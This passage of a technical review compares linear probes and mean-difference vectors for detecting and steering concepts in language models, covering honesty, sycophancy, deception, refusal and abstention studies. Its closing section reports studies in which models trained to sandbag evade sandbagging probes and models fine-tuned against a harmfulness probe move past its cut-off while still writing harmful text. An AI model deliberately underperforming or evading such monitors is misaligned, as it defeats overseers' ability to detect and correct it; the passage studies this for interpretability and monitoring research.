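Herbster and colleagues steered only along the probe direction, and it worked well. When the system prompt told Llama to deflect, a language model judge scored its honesty at 24 out of 100. Steering raised the score to 75, compared with 93 for a model told to be honest. Compassion rose from 25 to 78, compared with 81 for a model told to be compassionate. Coherence stayed at 87 or higher.

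For compassion, the probe and the mean difference had a cosine of 0.99, so the mean difference would probably have steered almost equally well, and the result is no reason to prefer the probe. Herbster and colleagues suggest that a probe may be the better choice where the classes overlap more. Honesty in Qwen would be a good test of this, but they did not steer with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results instead favor the mean difference, which steered better than the best-classifying directions in all three models in their main experiment.

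A trained probe provides a cut-off between the classes as well as a direction, and Herbster and colleagues used the cut-off to choose which tokens to push. If a token's score is on the wrong side, one of their methods moves it the same distance to the other side of the cut-off, and it leaves the other tokens alone. This preserved general capabilities better than pushing every token equally. Another method, which moves wrong-side tokens to a fixed target score, reduced capabilities when steering Llama toward honesty, because many tokens from unrelated tasks also scored near or below the cut-off.

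### Unwanted content in the mean difference

The mean difference can contain features unrelated to the concept, like formality in the earlier example about truth. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) give another example in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, which covers models that generate images. In the celebrity photographs they used, 97% of the people with blonde hair are female, so a direction for blonde hair can also encode gender.

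Suppose blonde hair shifts a hidden state by 1 unit along one axis, and being female shifts it by 3 units along a perpendicular axis. Suppose also that 97% of people with blonde hair are female, compared with 55% of people without it. The class averages then differ by 1 along the hair axis and by 3 × (0.97 − 0.55) = 1.26 along the gender axis. Steering toward blonde hair along the mean difference would therefore change gender more than hair.

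A classifier reduces this problem because gender also varies within each class. With a noise variance of 0.25 on both axes, the average within-class variance is 0.25 for hair and 1.49 for gender. The covariance-adjusted direction is (4, 0.84), which is 12° from the hair axis, while the mean difference is 52° from it. Here the probe direction is the better steering vector. But if the researcher picks photographs with the same share of women in both classes, the gender component of the mean difference disappears.

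Even without such a correlation, unpaired texts add random content. Take 72 texts per class, as in AxBench, and hidden states with 4,096 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each. Let the true difference between the classes have length 5. The random error in the mean difference then has a typical length of

√(4,096 × 2/72) ≈ 10.7

and the estimated direction has a cosine of only 0.42 with the true one.

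If the texts come in pairs that share 90% of this variation, for example because both answer the same instruction, subtracting one text from the other cancels the shared part. The error then falls to 3.4 and the cosine rises to 0.83, the same improvement as collecting ten times as many unpaired texts. The gain would be smaller in real models, where most of the variation lies along relatively few axes. The random error in the direction makes the push longer and probably adds to its side effects, but it is unlikely to move the output toward the concept.

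### Where a trained direction steers and the mean difference does not

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether a model acts on what a user wants from a message. Each test message shares something the user made, such as a birdhouse, and an earlier clause shows whether the user wants appreciation or criticism. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a probe at layer 24 distinguished the two intentions perfectly, even for phrasings not in its training data. But when users wanted appreciation, the model respected this only 65% of the time and otherwise offered feedback.

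Steering with the mean difference at layer 24 did not help, and strong steering tended to produce even more feedback. Kwon then switched to the logistic-regression direction and searched for a better layer. At layer 30, the share of replies that respected the user's wish rose from 65% to 82% and then 98% as steering strength increased. When three people, including Kwon, rated a subset of the replies blind, the share rose from 71% to 100%.

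Kwon changed the direction and the layer together, and did not test the mean difference at layer 30 or the logistic-regression direction at layer 24. The improvement may therefore come entirely from the layer. Earlier experiments showed that steering effects can vary greatly between layers with similar classification accuracy.

Kwon suggests that the mean difference failed because it mixed the user's intention with the model's habit of offering feedback. This is plausible, but the result is surprising given the worst-case argument. Unsteered, Qwen gave feedback more often to users who asked for criticism, so its behaviour depended on their intention. If that dependence were linear, steering along the mean difference should have shifted the behaviour in the right direction. Kwon computed the vector at the end of the prompt but added it while the model was writing, as in the experiment with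 invented countries, and this may have broken the argument's assumptions.

At the strength that worked best, the logistic-regression direction also sometimes made the model withhold criticism that the user had explicitly asked for. Three of the six models that Kwon tested already respected the wish for appreciation at least 82% of the time, so steering had little to correct.

Wang and colleagues compared directions for one image class, the kuvasz, a large white dog breed. One direction was the average hidden state of kuvasz images minus the average for all images. A separate image classifier recognised a kuvasz in 6.2% of the images steered with this direction, compared with 30.5% for a trained direction.

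They trained this direction with a Recursive Feature Machine. In each round, the method fits a predictor that separates the class from other images, measures which changes in the hidden state affect the prediction most, and gives those directions more weight in the next round. The steering vector combines the strongest directions after the last round.

Many images steered with the mean difference showed a dog standing in profile, which suggests an explanation similar to the one for blonde hair. The average kuvasz probably differs from the average image mostly in being a dog, so the mean difference may contain little about the breed. Steering with the trained direction also often produced the wrong breed, since the classifier labelled 20.7% of those images as malamutes and 10.9% as Great Pyrenees.

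The trained direction may also lie between a probe and the mean difference. Wang and colleagues computed it from images with added noise. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, they show that adding noise of variance σ² changes the best classifying direction to

w ∝ (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹Δμ

This is the formula for Sadeghi and Becker's series, with σ² in place of λ. The derivation is only a rough guide because it concerns the images themselves, while the steering uses hidden states. Only one class was tested, so the result shows that a trained direction can win by a wide margin, but not how often it does.

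### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, ran the same comparison in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, sycophancy, and awareness that a situation has serious consequences. Besides the mean difference and a logistic-regression probe, they included an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token when classifying a text.

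To measure steering, they showed the model a conversation without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. The steering effect is the normalised indirect effect that Marks and Tegmark used, with "YES" and "NO" as the answers, so 1 is the full gap in the model's answers between conversations with and without the behaviour.

Each cell gives the AUROC and then the steering effect at strength 2. A strength of 2 is twice the distance between the class averages along the direction. All four test sets differ from the training data.

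| Test set | Mean difference | Logistic regression | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, same answers in honest and deceptive settings | 0.992 / 0.05 | 0.974 / −0.09 | 0.989 / 0.01 |
| Deception, role-playing | 0.654 / 0.35 | 0.706 / 0.04 | 0.657 / 0.21 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.737 / 1.34 | 0.774 / 0.32 | 0.755 / 0.68 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.802 / 0.40 | 0.825 / within 0.07 of 0 | 0.861 / 0.77 |

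For role-playing and high stakes, the mean difference was the weakest detector of the three probes but had the largest steering effect, while logistic regression was the best detector and steered worst. For sycophancy, the attention probe was best at both detection and steering.

Bajwa and Poesio scaled the directions as Marks and Tegmark did, which made the mean difference's steering vectors longer and accounts for part of its lead. On the high-stakes conversations, the mean difference at strength 1 had about the same effect (0.72) as the attention probe at strength 2 (0.68). Bajwa and Poesio also chose the steering layers by the effect of the mean difference, which may have favoured it. The AUROCs come from one layer per behaviour, whereas the steering used five neighbouring layers, each with its own direction.

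The effects mostly disappeared when Bajwa and Poesio had the model write replies and another model rate them from 1 to 10. On the real conversations, the push that had an effect of 1.34 raised the high-stakes rating only from 1.67 to 2.38. On conversations similar to the training data, the mean difference raised it from 4.08 to 7.54, and the other two directions raised it to about 5.3. Each rating averages only 24 replies, and Bajwa and Poesio did not compare the model's ratings with human ratings.

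Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the training data caused the reversal for sycophancy. Each sycophantic reply repeats a false claim by the user and differs from the truthful reply mostly in its last word. They computed the mean difference from hidden states averaged over the whole reply, which mixes the last word with many others. The attention probe learned to give the last word more weight. A mean difference computed at the last token was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.879 on the arithmetic set, but Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with it.

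But averaging shortens the mean difference without changing its direction if the other words have the same average in both classes. These averages may differ, because the user is always wrong in the sycophantic examples, while 29% of the truthful replies agree with a user who is right. The mean difference may therefore include "the user is wrong" as well as "the assistant gives in", much as the blonde-hair direction includes gender.

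The reversal also depends on the measure. The attention probe made the model report sycophancy in a conversation it was reading, but only the mean difference made the model write sycophantic replies. At strength 1 on the arithmetic set, the mean difference raised the sycophancy rating of the model's own replies from about 1 to 9.42, while the attention probe left it at 1. The replies steered with the mean difference had a coherence rating of only 4.17, and at strength 2 the text broke down completely.

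### Conflicting instructions

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system prompt and a user give conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain English. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the system prompt in only 10% of such cases. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow.

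The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) at each method's best layer. The steering column shows how often the model followed the system prompt on four of the 41 conflicts, excluding broken replies.

| Direction | Balanced accuracy | Followed the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No push | – | 13.2% |
| Mean difference | 0.81 | not tested |
| Covariance-adjusted | 0.97 | 15.6% |
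| Logistic regression, all conflicts together | 0.92 | less than the average of four probes |
| Logistic regression, one conflict at a time | – | 11 to 26% |
| Average of four such probes | – | 53.0% |

The covariance-adjusted direction classified most accurately but barely steered the model. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added 0.000001 to the variance along each axis before inverting the covariance. This amount is about a ten-thousandth of the average variance that Sadeghi and Becker measured in the same model, so the direction lies at the extreme probe end of Sadeghi and Becker's series, where steering was weakest.

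The mean difference was only slightly more accurate than a classifier (0.80) that used facts such as the type of conflict and the wording of the prompts instead of the hidden states. The model follows the system prompt more often for some types of conflict than for others, so the mean difference over all conflicts probably contains information about the type of conflict as well as about which instruction the model follows. A probe trained on a single conflict avoids this problem because the type is always the same.

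Averaging several such probes increases the relative weight of what they share. Suppose each probe has length one, with a component of 0.5 along a shared direction and 0.87 along a direction of its own, and that all these directions are perpendicular to each other. Averaging four of the probes leaves the shared component at 0.5 but reduces the rest to 0.43, which raises the cosine with the shared direction from 0.5 to 0.76. A probe trained on all the conflicts together had a high cosine with the averaged probe but steered less well.

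The average worked on six of the eight combinations of conflict and instruction order. Some of those successes were measurement errors. For example, one reply in the future tense counted as obeying an instruction to write in the present tense, because the automatic check only looked for past-tense verbs. The result is still the clearest case of trained probes producing a useful steering vector, but the mean difference wasn't tested, so we don't know which method is better. The natural comparison would be an average of four mean differences, one per conflict.

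### Which behaviours are easy to steer

A concept that is easy to detect also tends to be easy to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied why steering works for some behaviours and not for others, testing Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. The steering vector is the average difference between the model's hidden states for the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that does not.

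Two measurements on the training data predicted how well steering worked. The first is directional agreement, the cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. If half the pairs differ along one direction and half along a perpendicular one, the average lies 45° from both. The second is how well the steering direction separates the two classes, measured by the gap between their average scores divided by the standard deviation. For Gaussian scores, this ratio also determines the AUROC. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose classes were further apart by this measure.

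This need not contradict the finding that the best detector is often not the best steering vector, because the comparisons differ. Braun compared behaviours using the same method, whereas AxBench and Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for the same concept.

Suppose that, for a clearly represented concept, the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.95 and a steering effect of 0.8, while the probe has an AUROC of 0.99 and a steering effect of 0.4. For a vaguer concept, the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.70 and an effect of 0.3, while the probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and an effect of 0.1. The clearer concept is easier to detect and to steer with both methods, but for each concept the probe detects better and steers worse than the mean difference.

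A likely reason for the pattern across behaviours is that when the model represents a concept consistently, the mean difference is clean, which helps both classification and steering. Choosing a more accurate direction for the same concept changes only how well the direction cancels unrelated variation, not how the model represents the concept.

The relationship across concepts doesn't always hold either. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, the mean difference separated the classes in one of the deception sets almost perfectly, but its steering effect there was only 0.05. On the high-stakes conversations, its AUROC was just 0.737, but its steering effect was 1.34. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on Gemma, the mean difference steered the model even though it classified only slightly better than chance.

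Braun also compared steering vectors built from training prompts written in seven ways. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well on average, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the behaviour affected steering more than the exact direction did, at least among mean-difference vectors.

### When a probe is a reasonable steering vector

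The quickest way to check whether a probe will steer about as well as the mean difference is to compute the cosine between the two directions, using the same hidden states for both. If the cosine is above about 0.9, a push of the same size along the probe should lose less than a tenth of the mean difference's effect, unless the part of the push perpendicular to the mean difference has an effect of its own. High cosines are most likely when the classes are far apart, when the dataset is small, or when the probe was trained with a strong regularisation penalty on hidden states that were not standardised.

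If the cosine is low, the researcher can still use a probe by choosing its penalty for steering instead of accuracy. In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment, this meant adding 10 to 316 times the average within-class variance. For sentiment, these intermediate directions steered better than the mean difference.

A trained direction is also worth trying when the classes differ in other ways that the researcher cannot balance, as with blonde hair and gender, or when the comparison class is very broad, as with one dog breed against all other images. If the data cover several situations, it may help to train a probe on each and average the resulting directions.

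In all these cases, the mean difference should also be tested, at the same layers and with the same side effect. The test should include replies the model writes itself, because in Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes test on real conversations, a large effect on the model's judgments barely carried over to its own writing.

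## What reading and steering each show about use

Researchers can choose a good steering vector by comparing directions at an equal side effect, but this doesn't show whether the model relies on that direction without steering. To find out, they combine three tests in which they use the direction to detect the concept, add it to the hidden state, and remove it.

### Detecting, adding and removing

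Let w be a direction of length one, and let g be the gradient introduced earlier, which gives the change in some output s for a small change in the hidden state. Adding αw changes s by about α(g·w). To remove w, the researcher subtracts the hidden state's component along it:

h becomes h − (w·h)w

This changes s by about −(w·h)(g·w).

Detection depends only on the scores w·h. A high AUROC shows that the hidden state contains information about the label, at least in texts like those tested. The scores don't depend on g, so the later layers could ignore this information completely.

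The effect of adding w to the hidden state depends on g·w. If the behaviour changes steadily as α grows, adding w is enough to change it. But the resulting hidden state may be one that no text would produce, so the model may never change its behaviour this way on its own.

The effect of removing a direction depends on both w·h and g·w, so removal gives the most direct evidence of use. If the behaviour changes, the model's output depended on the removed component. The test can still mislead, because later layers may have a second copy of the information, so that removing one copy changes little. Removal may also damage something unrelated. For example, if every hidden state scores about 10 along some direction, removing that direction can change every answer even though it separates no classes.

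A signal can also be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient. Suppose a model refuses a request only if it is both harmful and specific. Removing either signal stops the refusal, but adding the harmfulness signal to a vague request doesn't cause a refusal.

### Phrase boundaries that BERT could do without

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared detecting a property with removing it in BERT, an early Google language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property, such as part of speech, from BERT's last hidden states. They removed the directions it used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until a classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited hidden states. As a control, they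 removed the same number of random directions.

BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any removal. All the figures below except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | Words correct, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
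| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes detected phrase boundaries with 83 to 85% accuracy, but removing the phrase-boundary information did not hurt word prediction. Removing the coarse part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for random directions, so BERT's last step depended on it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the drop caused by removal, although six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

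The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Removing them lowered performance by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82. A hidden state in this version of BERT has only 768 entries, so most of the loss came from deleting nearly all of the hidden state, and the 87-point drop is not strong evidence that the model uses grammatical relations.

In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy before removal was about 58%. Removing information about where phrases start or end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden. It may also use them in earlier layers but not in the last one, so a test in which removal has little effect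 applies only to the layer and task tested.

### A sycophancy direction that steers but isn't needed

The forum post *A necessity check for linear safety probes* (2026) runs all three tests on the mean difference and on logistic-regression probes. It covers refusal and sycophancy across models from four families, but reports sycophancy results for only one Llama-3 model, at layer 12.

In that model, both directions detected sycophancy in new data with an AUROC of at least 0.91. Subtracting either one reduced sycophancy more as the strength increased. Removing the mean-difference direction entirely also reduced sycophancy, but removing the logistic-regression direction had no detectable effect.

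The formulas above show how a direction can pass the adding test and fail the removal test. The average output differs between the two classes by g·Δμ, and removing w takes away (w·Δμ)(g·w) of this. Suppose g points along the mean difference and w has a cosine of 0.3 with it. A push along w then has 30% of the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference, and a researcher can make up for this by pushing 3.3 times as hard. Removal can't be strengthened in this way, and it takes away only 0.3², or 9%, of the difference in output. With the cosines that Sadeghi and Becker measured, it would take away between 6 and 21%.

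The post does not report this cosine, so the calculation is only a possible explanation. The post's own explanation is that unrelated features, such as formality, contaminate the mean difference. To check for them, it removes the axis along which examples vary most within a class, recomputes the mean difference, and compares it with the original. For sycophancy, the two pointed in the same direction (a cosine of 1.00), so there was no such contamination along that axis. This fits the success of the mean difference but doesn't explain why logistic regression failed.

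The mean difference is not always the direction whose removal matters. For refusal in a Gemma-2 model, removing the logistic-regression direction reduced refusals, while removing the mean difference raised them by 3 points. Once the mean difference was corrected for the noisiest axis, removing it lowered refusals by 17 points.

The post proposes using the plain mean difference when its cosine similarity with the corrected one is at least 0.80, and the corrected one otherwise. This rule classified all 22 cases correctly, but the author chose the threshold using those same cases. The post also warns that later layers may rebuild a signal after it is removed.

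### A readable variable that did not change the bets

People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a drop in the price of a share they still own, than after a loss they have settled. Economists call this the realization effect. *Representation Without Control* examines whether Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, represents the difference between open and settled outcomes and acts on it.

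The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was open or settled, and computed the mean difference at layer 18 from 756 pairs. The settled version scored higher in 91% of 756 new pairs, where chance is 50%, and in 81% of pairs of casino and investment prompts that asked for a bet.

They then steered the model along this direction on 648 such prompts. Each prompt asked for the next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a level of risk from 1 to 5. At all five strengths, the median change was zero for both answers. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, whether they steered toward "settled" or "open".

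Another result doesn't depend on steering. If the model used the variable for its bets, pairs whose hidden states differed more along the direction should also differ more in their wagers. The correlation was 0.07 for wagers and 0.001 for the level of risk. Across all prompts, a score one standard deviation higher went with a wager 84 francs higher, but this difference fell to 5 francs after the researchers controlled for prompt type.

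The steering result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pushes may have been too small. The strongest had a length of 150. Hidden states in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 have a length of about 40,000, and Sadeghi and Becker steered with pushes a hundredth as long. If hidden states in the smaller version have a similar length, a push of 150 is less than half a percent of it. The paper rejects this explanation, arguing that a weak push should still have produced opposite shifts in opposite directions. But a push too weak to have an effect would leave the median at zero in both directions.

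Some evidence suggests that pushes of this size did affect the concept itself. When the researchers asked the model to label each scenario, a push of 100 toward "settled" raised the share it labeled settled from 14% to 20%, and the opposite push lowered it to 12%. That test used a slightly different direction and, by mistake, repeated the instruction in some prompts. Most likely, the model doesn't use the variable much when it bets. But the researchers steered at only one layer and one token, with one direction, so another direction might have changed the bets.

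### Why steering does not identify the model's own direction

The opposite error is to take successful steering as proof that the model uses the direction. For instance, the direction that Marks and Tegmark computed from merely likely text also flipped judgments of truth. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that it is never possible to identify a unique steering vector from behaviour.

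Let J be the matrix that gives the change in the score of every word in the vocabulary (its logit) for a small change in the hidden state. Steering with a vector v changes these scores by about αJv. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. For example, if the output depends on only the first two of three entries, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 7) steer identically. Any multiple of v₀ will do, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

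Most experiments measure much less than the scores of all words. If an experiment measures a single number s, whose gradient is g, only g·v matters. In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, v can vary along 4,095 directions perpendicular to g without changing g·v. A vector with a cosine of 0.2 with g changes s as much as a vector along g that is a fifth as long. Successful steering therefore shows that v lies partly along g, but it does not limit what else v contains.

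Venkatesh and Kurapath computed mean differences for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then added a random perpendicular vector to each mean difference. Classifiers scored the texts produced with and without the added vector, and the scores differed by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The researchers count differences below 0.2 as negligible.

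They also measured the change in the words' scores. The addition moved these scores 85 to 105% as far as the steering vector itself did in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama. The two vectors were therefore equivalent in their effect on the measured trait but not on the model's output as a whole.

Venkatesh and Kurapath see equivalence even here, because replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length moved the scores further than adding a perpendicular one. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector caused 67 to 73% of the change that replacement caused. But we would expect about 71% from geometry alone. Replacing one vector with a perpendicular one of the same length moves the hidden state √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular vector, and 1/√2 is 0.71. The Qwen result is therefore what one would expect if every direction affected the scores.

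Their estimate of how many directions the model ignores has a similar weakness. They count the directions along which the hidden states of 200 prompts vary, and treat the rest as having no effect on the output. But the hidden states of 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions, however many directions affect the later layers. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions along which the states vary are the ones that affect the output.

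The basic argument doesn't depend on these measurements, and it implies that researchers can rule out more of the candidate vectors by measuring more outputs. For example, two vectors that raise formality equally may still differ in their side effects on neutral text.

### Pushing a model toward "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models with a direction for "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions, such as who directed a film. The prompt allowed the answer "I don't know", and each model gave its most likely answer and five random samples. An error counted as uncertain if none of the six answers was correct and at most two samples repeated the wrong answer. It counted as confident if at least four samples repeated the wrong answer.

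The steering vector was the mean hidden state for questions where none of the six answers was correct, minus the mean for questions where at least one was. The models abstained on 57 to 78% of the questions, and abstentions made up most of the first group. The vector therefore mainly separates questions a model would abstain on from questions it would answer correctly.

The table gives the rise in abstentions, in percentage points, at an equal side effect.

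| Questions and direction | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, mean difference | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, probe direction | 32 | 28 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors, mean difference | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers, mean difference | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Steering changed far more uncertain errors than confident ones, but so did a stronger push in a random direction. The pattern therefore does not by itself show that the model has an internal "unknown" signal that is nearly strong enough to cause an abstention on the uncertain questions, with steering supplying the rest.

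A simpler explanation is that uncertain answers change easily. A model that always gives its most likely answer switches when a push exceeds that answer's lead over the next. If a wrong answer leads "I don't know" by 0.3 and a push shifts the balance by 0.5 the other way, the model abstains. If the lead is 3, the same push leaves the answer unchanged. The difference between uncertain and confident errors is therefore weak evidence about which direction the model uses.

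The comparison with the random direction is more informative. At an equal side effect, the mean difference produced 3 to 18 times as many new abstentions as the random direction, so the output responds to this direction in particular. Testing whether the model's ordinary abstentions depend on it would require removing the direction and checking whether they become rarer. Sadeghi and Becker did not run this test, since they only added and rotated.

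Steering also did not bring out hidden knowledge. For some questions the models answered wrongly, at least one of the five samples was correct. Pushing toward "unknown" corrected 11, 3 and 3% of these errors in the three models, and a random push corrected 6, 6 and 9%. Each model had only 33 to 71 such questions, so these differences could be due to chance.

### Two explanations for the gap

If a probe detects a concept well but steers badly, the model may not use the information the probe detects. Or the model may use the concept, but the probe's direction may be suited to detecting it and not to steering.

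If the first explanation is right, every direction for the concept should fail to steer the model, including the mean difference and directions trained on the model's output, even at strengths that visibly disturb the text. Erasing everything a linear classifier can read about the concept should also do no more harm than erasing random directions, as happened with phrase boundaries in BERT. The most thorough check is to copy the whole hidden state from one text into another that differs only in the concept. If the output stays the same, nothing at that place in the model passes the concept on.

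If the second explanation is right, another direction from the same texts should steer at the same layer and with the same side effect. The probe should also steer better after a stronger penalty turns it toward the mean difference, or after Haufe and colleagues' conversion from filter to pattern. The truthfulness and sentiment results in Sadeghi and Becker's models fit this explanation. So does the sycophancy result in the Llama-3 model, where removing the mean difference changed the behaviour but removing the probe direction did not.

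Realization status in Gemma fits the first explanation better because even the mean difference failed to steer, though this is uncertain because the pushes were small and applied at only one layer. For "unknown", the probe steered about as well as the mean difference in two of the three models, so there was little gap to explain.

Both explanations can also be true at once. Suppose true statements contain more common words than false ones, but the model uses something else to judge whether they are true. A probe may then detect mostly the common words, while the mean difference includes both the words and whatever the model uses. Steering with the mean difference would then work, even though the probe detects something irrelevant to the model's judgment. Testing for this requires texts in which common words and truth don't occur together, such as true statements made of rare words. If the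 probe's score on these texts depends on the words while the model's answers depend on the truth, the probe is detecting word frequency rather than truth.

### Choosing directions for truth and harm

A monitor that flags deceptive or harmful text only has to detect it, so it can rely on information the model doesn't use. But it has to keep working on text unlike its training data, and several studies found that probes don't. *False Sense of Security* (2025) finds that probes for harmful requests do poorly on new kinds of data and respond to trigger words and other surface patterns. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than guessing, after the researchers removed the most predictive words.

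*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The researchers trained models to sandbag without mentioning it in their output. The probes had an AUROC of 0.51 on these models, compared with 0.89 in the usual evaluation. For biased answers, the figures were 0.58 and 0.74. A researcher choosing between probes should therefore compare their accuracy on data without the obvious words, rather than on more of the same data.

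Whether the model uses the direction matters once someone trains the model against the monitor. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* trained models that lacked a working refusal mechanism to lower the score of a harmfulness probe. When the probe stayed fixed, the models shifted their hidden states across its cut-off but still wrote mostly harmful text. Another linear classifier could still have detected the harmfulness in the shifted states.

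Testing an intervention requires measuring what the model writes and comparing methods at an equal side effect. Reading and steering can also use different directions. In their abstention experiment, Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to select questions and steered only those along the mean difference. For the same loss of correct answers, this increased abstention on uncertain errors more than steering every question did (by 29 points against 25 in LLaMA, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma). Selecting questions by the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer worked better than the probe in some models and worse in others, so the probe was not essential.

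Probes for truth have an additional problem, which is that the labels can be wrong. Suppose people label 1,000 statements and get 100 of them wrong because of popular misconceptions. A direction that tracks popular belief agrees with all 1,000 labels, while one that tracks the truth agrees with 900. Choosing the direction with the highest accuracy on these labels would select the one for popular belief, and steering along it would make the model repeat the misconceptions more often.

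Steering along a truth direction need not make a model more honest, even if the direction was found with perfect labels. When Marks and Tegmark shifted models' activations on false statements toward "true", the models labelled the statements "TRUE", so successful steering made their answers wrong. The direction tracked whether a statement the model was reading was true, whereas honesty is about whether the model reports what it has reason to believe. Herbster and colleagues came closer to testing honesty, because they scored whether a model admitted a mistake it knew about.
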